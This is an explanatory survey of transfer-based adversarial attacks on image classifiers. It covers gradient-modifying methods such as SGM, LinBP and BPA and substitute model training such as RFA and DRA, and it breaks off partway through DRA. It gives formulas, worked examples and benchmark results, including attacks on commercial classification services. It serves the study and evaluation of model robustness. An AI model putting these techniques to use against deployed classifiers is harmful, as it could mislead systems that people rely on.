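# How transfer-based adversarial attacks are classified: gradient computation, substitute model training and other groupings

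## What a transfer attack is and which of its parts can be changed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern of changes to the pixel values, called a perturbation. A transfer-based attack computes the perturbation on one classifier and uses it against another. The attacker has full access to the first classifier, the *substitute model* (also called the "surrogate" or "source" model), but does not know the weights or architecture of the second, the *victim model*. Such attacks work because a perturbation that causes errors in one network often causes errors in others that do the same task, a property known as *transferability*.

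Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred methods for raising transferability and sorted them into six classes. Other benchmarks use four or five classes and group the methods differently. The classification affects evaluation because Wang and colleagues compare each method only with others in its class.

### What the attacker knows

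A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs. In a query attack, which is one kind of black-box attack, the attacker repeatedly sends the victim an image and adjusts it based on the output. Score-based query attacks use the victim's confidence in each class, while decision-based ones use only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead crafts the image offline, on the substitute. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) rates query attacks as more powerful, because they use information about the target, and transfer attacks as stealthier and cheaper. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also describes query attacks as less stealthy, because they need regular, extensive access to the victim.

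The usual threat model, meaning what the attacker may know and do, is stricter than "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know how the victim resizes and crops its inputs, but looser because the attacker knows the victim's training data. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, the TA-Bench paper, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the attacker know that data and nothing else. The attacker can then train a substitute on the same images or download one that somebody else has trained on them. However, the operator of a commercial service has no reason to publish its training data.

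### From first observation to black-box attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that they transfer between networks. They split the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations made for one network produced an error rate of 26.2% on a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and 5.9% on one trained on the other half. Random noise of similar strength produced about 2.5%. Transfer depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. When they increased its standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still produced less than 3%.

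Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs and learn similar weights when trained for the same task, so a direction that harms one should harm another. As evidence, they reported that when a deep network and a simple linear (softmax) classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The explanation fits large models less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of different models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were orthogonal to each other. The models' decision boundaries did align well, which explains some of the transfer but is a weaker claim than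 shared weights.

By then transfer had already been used in a working attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) queried the victim, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. The victim then misclassified 84.24% of the images they crafted. A few months later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that the substitute and victim can be different kinds of model. In one test, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to mislead a logistic regression. The paper also reported misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, using 800 queries for each.

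Liu and colleagues crafted images on ready-made ImageNet models, without querying the victim, and fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Most later transfer attacks also send no queries, but the benchmarks test them on victims that share the substitute's training data.

### Goal, budget and score

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it give the class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones made with the methods of the time almost never kept their target label on a second model. Wang and colleagues allow untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted ones 300.

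The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the change to any single colour value. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 16, about 6% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Under 8/255 it must stay between 112 and 128. This is a limit on the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm. Some tests instead limit its overall length, the $\ell_2$ norm, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay unchanged. Wang and colleagues test at 16/255 and Li and colleagues at 8/255, so results from the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

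The two benchmarks also score in opposite directions. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x^{adv}) \neq y}{\text{number of adversarial images}}$$

Here $f$ is the victim, $x^{adv}$ the altered image and $y$ its true label. A higher success rate means a stronger attack. Victim accuracy is the share of altered images that the victim still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On the same set of images, the two add up to 100%. Li and colleagues prefer accuracy because a sensible success rate often requires images that every victim classified correctly before the attack, so each new victim would change the test set. They average accuracy over all victims and then over all choices of substitute.

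### One step, then many

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f'(x), y)\right)$$

The substitute is $f'$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss changes as each colour value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

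An image of three grey pixels might have the values 153, 102 and 51, or 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The substitute model multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1 and adds the results to get 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.2. A positive sum means "cat" and a negative one "dog", so the model correctly classifies the image as a cat. The loss grows as the sum falls, so each component of its gradient has the opposite sign to the corresponding weight. With the standard logistic loss, the gradient is (−0.90, 1.35, −0.45). The attack uses only the signs of these components, so with a change of 16/255 per pixel it subtracts 16 from the first and third pixels and adds 16 to the second, which gives 137, 118 and 35. The sum falls to −0.18, and the model now classifies the image as a dog. With a change of 8/255, the sum would be 0.01 and the classification would still be "cat".

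A victim with the weights 3, −3 and −2 also gives the clean image 0.2. On the altered image, the changes to the first two pixels lower its sum and the change to the third raises it. The sum ends at −0.05, so the attack narrowly transfers. A victim with the weights 2, −2 and −1 also starts at 0.2 but ends at 0.01, so it still classifies the image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general condition for transfer: the perturbation must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss (roughly, point the same way), and $\epsilon$ must be large enough. This is much easier with real images than with three pixels because they have many more values. If an image has $n$ values and the average weight has size $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

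The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f'(x_t), y)\right)\right), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and Clip limits each value's change from the original to at most $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues take 10 steps of 1.6/255, which can add up to exactly their budget of 16/255. Li and colleagues take 100 steps of 1/255 with a budget of only 8/255, so they rely heavily on clipping to stay within it.

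On the three-pixel classifier, ten small steps end exactly where one large step does, because every step follows the signs of the same fixed weights. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, and recomputing it at each step raises the attack's success rate considerably on the substitute but lowers it on other models. The table gives the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured for images crafted on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which are built quite differently. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, a running sum of past gradients.

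| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Going from one step (FGSM) to ten (I-FGSM) doubles the success rate on the substitute, to almost 100%, but lowers it on all twelve of the other models and defences tested. This is better evidence of overfitting than I-FGSM's 7.5% success rate on ViT, because FGSM also does poorly on ViT, whose architecture is very different from the substitute's. Each I-FGSM step follows whatever raises the substitute's loss at the current point, including bends in the loss that come from the substitute's own weights and that no other network shares.

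Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen the same thing ten years earlier and suggested the same cause, but did not test it. They found that 47% of FGSM images and 33% of iterative ones transferred from Inception v3, a Google network, to its successor, v4. Part of that gap arose because they counted only images that had already fooled the source model. Over all images, the error rates were 45% and 42%. Wang and colleagues count every image, so their result does not have this weakness.

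Taking many steps doesn't always hurt transfer either. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps with a standard optimiser and got images that transferred about as well as one-step ones, but their average distortion was around 23 levels, more than a 16/255 budget allows. Their low-distortion images transferred badly. Under a tight budget, one step underfits the substitute and many steps overfit it, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes. That paper added momentum, which steadies the direction from step to step and nearly doubles I-FGSM's success on ViT.

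### The parts of the attack

Momentum changes only one part of I-FGSM. Most later methods also change a single part, but a different one. Reading the formula from the inside out shows which parts can be changed.

| Part | In plain I-FGSM | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one ready-trained classifier | fine-tune it first, or attack several together |
| Input | the current image as it stands | resize and pad it at random before each gradient |
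| Forward and backward pass | the network's ordinary computation | alter how the gradient travels back through the layers |
| Loss | error at the output | measure disruption in a middle layer |
| Gradient | computed at a single point | average it over nearby points |
| Update | sign, fixed step, clip | add momentum |

The software in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is based on this idea. Its attack loop has blocks for transforming the input, calculating the gradient, choosing the direction and making the step, and each method replaces the block it improves. Methods that retrain the substitute do so in a preparation stage before the loop starts. When everything else is identical, a difference in results must come from the replaced block.

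Most classifications group methods by the part of the attack that their main innovation changes. Li and colleagues say they divide methods by "main innovations" and call the division rough. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) takes a similar approach, basing its five categories on the general machine learning pipeline. Attacks that train a network to produce the perturbation in one forward pass have no loop to divide into parts at attack time, and both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put them in a separate category.

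The rule leaves two things to judgement. *SoK* (2023) observes that attacks share one structure but may advance *one or more* aspects of it, so whoever classifies an attack has to decide which advance is the main one. They also have to decide which parts to group together. For example, variance tuning corrects each gradient with gradients from neighbouring points. Wang and colleagues put it in the same class as momentum, but Li and colleagues put it under gradient computation, with methods that rewrite the backward pass, and group momentum with input augmentation and the optimiser.

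## Gradient computation: changing the forward or backward pass of a fixed model

TA-Bench uses "gradient computation" for methods that take a well-trained substitute and change either its loss or the way it computes gradients. It also labels these methods "DNN-specific" because they depend on the inner design of the deep neural network, while input augmentations and optimisers work on any architecture. Unlike substitute model training, these methods keep the substitute's weights fixed.

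Li and colleagues include three kinds of method in the "DNN-specific" category. SGM, LinBP, ConBP, PNA and SE change the forward or backward pass. Feature attacks such as FIA and NAA compute the loss at a middle layer. VT, IR and TAIG compute the loss at the output, and they fit the "DNN-specific" label poorly because nothing in them depends on the architecture.

In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies together the derivatives of the layers, last to first, until it reaches the image. An attacker can alter either pass because each attack step uses only the resulting gradient. For example, the attacker can change a derivative in the backward pass and leave the substitute's predictions unchanged. The attack then no longer uses the true gradient of the substitute's loss, but this is acceptable if the adversarial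 images fool the victim more often.

### SGM: favouring the skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced the skip gradient method, SGM, for ResNets and similar networks. A ResNet is a stack of blocks. Each block runs its input $z_i$ through a few layers, the residual module $f_{i+1}$, and adds the result to an untouched copy of the input:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

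The untouched copy travels along the skip connection. The derivative of the block is 1 (from the skip connection) plus the derivative of the module, and the gradient of the whole network contains one such factor per block. SGM multiplies the module's part by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_N} \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} \left(\gamma \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} + 1\right) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

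Here $N$ is the number of blocks, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary gradient. Multiplying out the brackets for three blocks gives eight routes from the loss back to the image. The route that uses only skip connections is not reduced, while the one through all three modules is multiplied by $\gamma^3$, which is 1/8 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. The extra multiplication adds almost no computation.

The idea came from an experiment on ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient from passing through some of the last three modules and tested the resulting images on VGG-19, a network without skip connections. Skipping the last two modules raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note in the longer journal version, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, that success falls if the gradient uses only skip connections, because it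 then carries too little information about the input. The method therefore uses a decay factor to weaken the gradient through the modules instead of blocking it completely.

SGM helps more when the substitute has more skip connections. Against Inception v3, with the decay factor $\gamma$ at 0.5, it raised the success rate of a ten-step attack from 23.2% to 28.9% with ResNet-18 as the substitute, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has far denser skip connections. The best $\gamma$ was about 0.5 for DenseNets and 0.2 for ResNets. It barely changed with the victim, so an attacker can tune it on models they already have.

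### LinBP: ignoring the ReLUs

LinBP (linear backpropagation) changes the derivative of a different component, the ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each layer. A ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so units with negative inputs block the gradient in the backward pass.

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) started from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear, which implies that a more linear substitute should work better. They deleted the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack a wide ResNet. The success rate of I-FGSM rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, but that of one-step FGSM fell from 39.5% to 28.7%. Deleting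 ReLUs also makes the network less accurate, and a substitute that predicts badly has gradients unlike the victim's. Fine-tuning the altered network for the best number of epochs raised the success rates to 91.4% for I-FGSM and 55.4% for FGSM, though an attacker could not know that number in advance.

LinBP gets the same benefit without any retraining. It runs the forward pass normally and the backward pass as if the later ReLUs weren't there:

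$$\tilde{\nabla}_x L = \frac{dL}{dz_g}\, W_d \cdots W_k\, \frac{dz_h}{dx}$$

The $W$s are the weights of layers $k$ to $d$, $z_g$ is the network's output, and $z_h$ is the output of the earlier layers, which LinBP differentiates in the usual way. On the same victim, LinBP reached 91.6% with I-FGSM and 55.6% with FGSM. The attacker has to choose the starting layer $k$, which strongly affects the results. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues chose $k$ separately for each substitute, using 500 images outside the test set.

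In residual blocks, removing the ReLUs' zeros from the backward pass increases the gradient through the module until it outweighs the one through the skip connection, the opposite of the intended effect of SGM. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the module's gradient by a factor $\alpha$ that restores its usual size. For a module with weight matrices $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$, the block's derivative becomes $1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}$.

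### One block, three gradients

Suppose a residual block acts directly on two pixel values, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$. (Networks usually centre their inputs, so negative values are normal.) Its module has two ReLU units. Unit A receives $3z_1 - 4z_2 = 7$ and outputs 7. Unit B receives $5z_1 + 10z_2 = -5$ and outputs 0. The block adds both outputs to $z_1$ and leaves $z_2$ unchanged, which gives 8 and −1. Suppose also that the loss rises by 1 whenever either of these numbers rises by 1.

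| Backward pass | Through the skip connection | Through the module | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | (3, −4) | (4, −3) | raise $z_1$, lower $z_2$ |
| SGM, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | (1, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.6, 0.2) | raise both |
| LinBP | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (5, 4) | raise both |

In the ordinary pass, unit B contributes nothing because its input is negative. SGM shrinks unit A's contribution to a fifth. LinBP adds unit B's weights (5, 10), so the module's gradient becomes (8, 6). This gradient has length 10, twice the ordinary gradient's length of 5, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the gradient is scaled to (4, 3).

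Both methods reverse the change to $z_2$, which makes the step less effective on the substitute. If each pixel moves by a small amount $\delta$, the ordinary step raises the substitute's loss by $7\delta$, while the altered steps raise it by only $\delta$. But on a victim whose gradient is (2, 2), the ordinary step leaves the loss unchanged and the altered steps raise it by $4\delta$. The attacker accepts a smaller increase in loss on the substitute and hopes that it carries over to the victim.

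### ConBP and BPA: smoothing the corners

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the ReLU's derivative with a gradual one. Their method, ConBP, uses softplus in the backward pass, a function that bends smoothly where ReLU has a corner. The derivative of softplus is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta u}}$$

where $u$ is the unit's input and $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is. With $\beta = 1$, a unit with input −0.5 passes on 38% of the gradient, while one with input −5, like unit B above, passes on less than 1%. ReLU would block both and LinBP would let both through in full.

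BPA, from *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), replaces ReLU's derivative with that of SiLU, another smooth variant of ReLU. It also changes the backward pass through max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. Max-pooling normally sends the whole gradient back to that largest value. BPA uses a softmax to divide the gradient among all the values in the window, with larger values getting larger shares. For a window holding 3, 2, 1 and 0, a plain softmax would give shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

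### Methods for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Its blocks contain an attention layer, through which tokens take in information from each other, and a small network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. The core of the attention layer is a product $Z = AV$, where $V$ holds the tokens' content and the attention weights $A$ set how much each token takes from every other. Both depend on the image, so a change to the image reaches the output in two ways:

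$$dZ = (dA)\,V + A\,(dV)$$

PNA ("pay no attention") treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so the gradient flows through each attention layer only via the value vectors.

Later methods adjust the same gradients more selectively. TGR scales them after each attention layer or MLP and removes the most extreme ones. ATT adapts the scaling to each layer to reduce the gradient's variance, and discards some patches. VDC adds virtual connections only in the backward pass, so gradients from deeper blocks reach earlier blocks directly. FPR is one of the few methods that work mainly on the forward pass. It diversifies the attention maps and stabilizes the tokens with a running memory of their earlier values.

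SGM can also be applied to transformers, because their blocks have skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues apply the decay factor to both the attention layer and the MLP, so a gradient that passes through both is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. The gain is smaller than on a ResNet. With VGG-16 as the victim, SGM raised the success rate of a plain iterative attack from 16.3% to 21.0% when the substitute was a ViT, and from 45.0% to 58.7% when it was ResNet-50. Adding SGM to TGR also raised the success rate, though by less than half a percentage point on some victims.

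### What dependence on architecture costs

An attack that modifies a model component can run only on substitutes that have it. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues tried ten substitutes and could run SGM on eight, PNA on four and ConBP on three. The table gives average victim accuracy for five of the ten, with plain I-FGSM as the back-end. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and a dash marks a method they could not run.

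| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM alone | 87.8% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| SGM | 72.6% | – | – | 85.7% | 90.6% |
| LinBP | 75.8% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| ConBP | 73.5% | 85.5% | 91.0% | – | – |
| PNA | – | – | – | 88.1% | 93.6% |

SGM favours gradients that pass through skip connections, so it does not apply to VGG-19, which has none. PNA requires attention layers. ConBP requires ReLUs, but the newer networks already use smooth activation functions. ConBP and PNA were never run on the same substitute model in TA-Bench, so it contains no direct comparison between them, even though they belong to the same part of the same category.

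LinBP ran on all ten networks, but it strengthened I-FGSM only on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, the three on which ConBP could also run. It weakened I-FGSM on the other seven. A method designed around ReLUs seems to help little on networks without them, at least with this simple back-end. With a stronger back-end, LinBP on ConvNeXt was among the best attacks in the benchmark.

Later work has eased some of these limits. Inception v3 has no skip connections, but its blocks send the input along four parallel paths with one to three convolutional layers each. Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply the gradient by $\gamma$ at every convolutional layer, which shrinks it more along longer paths. This raised the success rate of a plain iterative attack from Inception v3 against VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%. The method still doesn't help when VGG-19 is the substitute. Its gradient has only one path,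 so the decay would shrink every entry equally without changing the signs, which are all the attack uses.

### Scores in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the later methods under one set of conditions, with MI-FGSM as the default back-end. They ran the convolutional methods on ResNet-50 and the transformer methods on a ViT. Their published averages include the substitute model, on which nearly every method scores close to 100%, so the averages below cover only the other seven models and five defences. A higher average means a stronger attack.

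| Method | Substitute | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 47.5% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| BPA | ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 84.9% | 65.3% | 64.0% |
| PNA with PatchOut | ViT | 69.3% | 53.9% | 64.2% | 50.1% |
| VDC | ViT | 74.2% | 59.1% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
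| TGR | ViT | 80.3% | 61.4% | 75.1% | 58.6% |
| FPR | ViT | 83.6% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 59.0% |
| ATT | ViT | 79.7% | 63.0% | 81.6% | 60.9% |
| LL2S | ViT | 90.1% | 79.1% | 92.7% | 73.6% |

PatchOut, which Wang and colleagues test together with PNA, randomly drops patches of the perturbation. LL2S changes a transformer in several ways, including making its attention sparser, shuffling its attention heads and adding learned tokens. The learned tokens make it a less clear example of a fixed model.

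SGM and LinBP tie on average but do well on different victims. LinBP is much stronger on VGG-16 and weaker on Swin. On PiT, another transformer, it scores 22.7%, against 22.5% for MI-FGSM alone. The ViT rows don't show how much each method adds, because Wang and colleagues report MI-FGSM only with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They also don't show that the transformer methods beat SGM, because the substitute differs too.

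### Why a wrong gradient might transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, which is more similar across networks than high-level features are, but they did not measure this directly. The later success on Inception v3 shows that skip connections aren't essential, and Wang, Mo and colleagues now propose the broader principle that gradients from shorter paths should dominate those from longer ones. Their theoretical argument builds on earlier work suggesting that a perturbation transfers better the more directly it moves an image away from the training data. They prove that, for some value of $\gamma$, SGM's gradient aligns with that direction at least as well as the ordinary gradient does. The proof covers a single residual block with two inputs and one particular loss, and they present it as one possible explanation.

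LinBP's success was originally attributed to linearity, but there is evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that ConBP, which is smooth but not linear, did as well as LinBP or better, and concluded that smoothness is what helps. In TA-Bench, ConBP also scored slightly higher than LinBP on all three substitute models that could run it. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation* includes a cleaner test that changed only the derivative of ReLU. With Inception v3 as the victim, the success rate was 16.3% for the ordinary backward pass, 27.2% for LinBP and 29.4% for BPA. BPA did best on all nine victims, although it makes the network less linear than LinBP does.

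A more linear backward pass is therefore not always better, but the choice between linear and smooth accounted for only about a sixth of the gain on Inception v3. Most of the gain came from letting gradient through units that ReLU would have shut off, which LinBP and BPA both do. The source of BPA's 22-point lead over LinBP in the 2026 benchmark is also unclear. The lead never exceeded 3.5 points in the ReLU-only test, so the change to max-pooling or the choice of settings probably accounts for much of the rest.

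According to *Rethinking the Backward Propagation*, ReLU and max-pooling truncate the gradient and make it an imprecise guide to the loss. This can't be literally true at the current image, where the ordinary gradient is the exact slope of the loss, but it makes more sense for a step of finite size. A ReLU unit whose input is just below zero has no effect at the current image but may switch on after a small change, and the ordinary gradient doesn't account for this.

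That reading suggests these methods may simply be better at raising the loss on any model. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proved something close to this for a two-layer network with random weights. On average, LinBP's gradient lies exactly along the line to the ideal adversarial example, while the ordinary gradient has an extra term that moves it off that line. LinBP should therefore strengthen white-box attacks too. Wu and colleagues likewise found that SGM improves one-step attacks on the substitute, except at budgets below 2/255. But better optimisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it doesn't reliably improve transfer. I-FGSM beat FGSM on the substitute in both Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test and Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, but it transferred better than FGSM only in the CIFAR-10 test.

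*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains transferability through interactions between pixels rather than through skip connections or linearity. An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing several pixels together and the sum of their separate effects. The paper proves that LinBP produces perturbations with smaller interactions than an ordinary multi-step attack does. Such perturbations rely less on particular combinations of pixels, to which another network may respond differently. The proof applies to a simplified LinBP that takes infinitely many tiny steps and omits the sign and clipping operations that the real attack uses at every step.

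## Substitute model training: changing the model before the attack

SGM, LinBP and similar methods alter a network's gradients but not its weights. An attacker can also change the network itself. In TA-Bench, "substitute model training" means training or fine-tuning a classifier so that attacks on it transfer better, then running an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM on it. The phrase predates TA-Bench and originally meant something else.

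### Two meanings of the phrase

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, "substitute model training" is the step in which the attacker builds a copy of the victim. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no large training set and sees only the label that the victim gives to each image. The attacker collects a few suitable images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, and asks the victim to label them. After training a first copy on these labels, the attacker uses it to choose further images:

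$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set of images in round $\rho$, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the victim's label for image $x$, and $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the copy's output for that label. The attacker makes a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction that changes the copy's output most. The attacker then has the victim label the new images, retrains the copy and repeats the process. When Papernot and colleagues chose the new images with random noise instead, the copies failed to learn.

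The training set doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues cut ten rounds to 3,600 queries by extending only 400 randomly chosen images in each round after the third. Against Amazon's classifier, increasing the queries from 800 to 6,400 raised the success rate of attacks made with a neural network copy from 87.44% to 96.78%, but barely improved the 96.19% rate of attacks made with a logistic regression copy.

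Papernot's attacker trains a model to answer like one particular victim. The attacker in TA-Bench has the victim's training data, never contacts the victim, and trains a model to produce adversarial images that fool as many victims as possible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a 2018 survey, had already separated attackers who have a large dataset from those who must build one by querying the victim, but it described the substitute in both cases as an approximation of the victim's decision boundary.

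Confusing the two meanings leads to misjudging who is at risk and which defences would help. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own scans and sells access to it. TA-Bench is poor evidence of the hospital's risk because all its victim models were trained on public data. A query attack could still work, but the hospital could log or limit the queries. But if a company trains its classifier on public data, limiting queries does nothing against an attacker who sends only the finished image.

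The success rates aren't comparable either, because the attack on Amazon's classifier could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3 of its range, almost five times the 16/255 that Wang and colleagues allow.

### RFA: a slightly robust substitute

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used a defence to improve an attack. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images at every step and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. The training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

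$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ limits the perturbations used in training, not those of the final attack. TA-Bench lists the method as RFA.

Targeted attacks on convolutional victims did best with $\epsilon = 0.1$, where $\epsilon$ is the overall length of the perturbation on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, changing every value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 16/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 24, roughly 240 times as long. The table gives targeted success rates for a ResNet-50 substitute, using 300 steps and a budget of 16/255.

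| Training of the substitute | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($\epsilon$ = 0) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| $\epsilon$ = 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

ViT and CLIP, a transformer that matches images with written descriptions, were easier to fool with a more robust substitute than the one that suited convolutional networks. Success against the convolutional networks kept falling as $\epsilon$ rose above 1. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore has to compromise on how robust to make the substitute. If the victim has had adversarial training, a more robust substitute works much better.

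Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every step includes an attack. Springer and colleagues avoided this extra computation by using robust ResNet-50s that others had published, so they tested no other architecture as the substitute.

### DRA: learning the direction away from real images

Classifiers perform well on images like their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned from this that an attack should push an image away from the real images of its class, where every model is likely to perform badly, rather than just across one model's decision boundary.

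The ideal direction comes from the gradient of $\log p_D(x|y)$, where $p_D(x|y)$ is the probability density of image $x$ among real images of class $y$. Nobody knows this density for photographs. An ordinary attack uses the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ instead, where $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the substitute's confidence in the class. DRA (distribution-relevant attack) fine-tunes the substitute to bring its gradient closer to the ideal one. The average squared distance between them is

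$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y)\right\|^2$$

This seems to require the unknown gradient. But when the square is multiplied out, only one term that depends on the substitute contains the unknown gradient, and integration by parts turns it into something the attacker can compute. Apart from a constant, the distance equals

$$L_{DCG} = \mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\right\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

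The trace, tr, adds up the curvature of the log-confidence in every pixel direction.

A one-dimensional example shows how this recovers the true gradient without measuring it. Suppose the real values of a class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The true gradient is then $-x/4$. Let the substitute's gradient be $-ax$. Its mean square is $4a^2$ and its curvature is $-a$, so the loss is $4a^2 - 2a$. The loss is 2 at $a = 1$, 0 at $a = 0$ and lowest at $a = 1/4$, where the substitute's gradient matches the true one.

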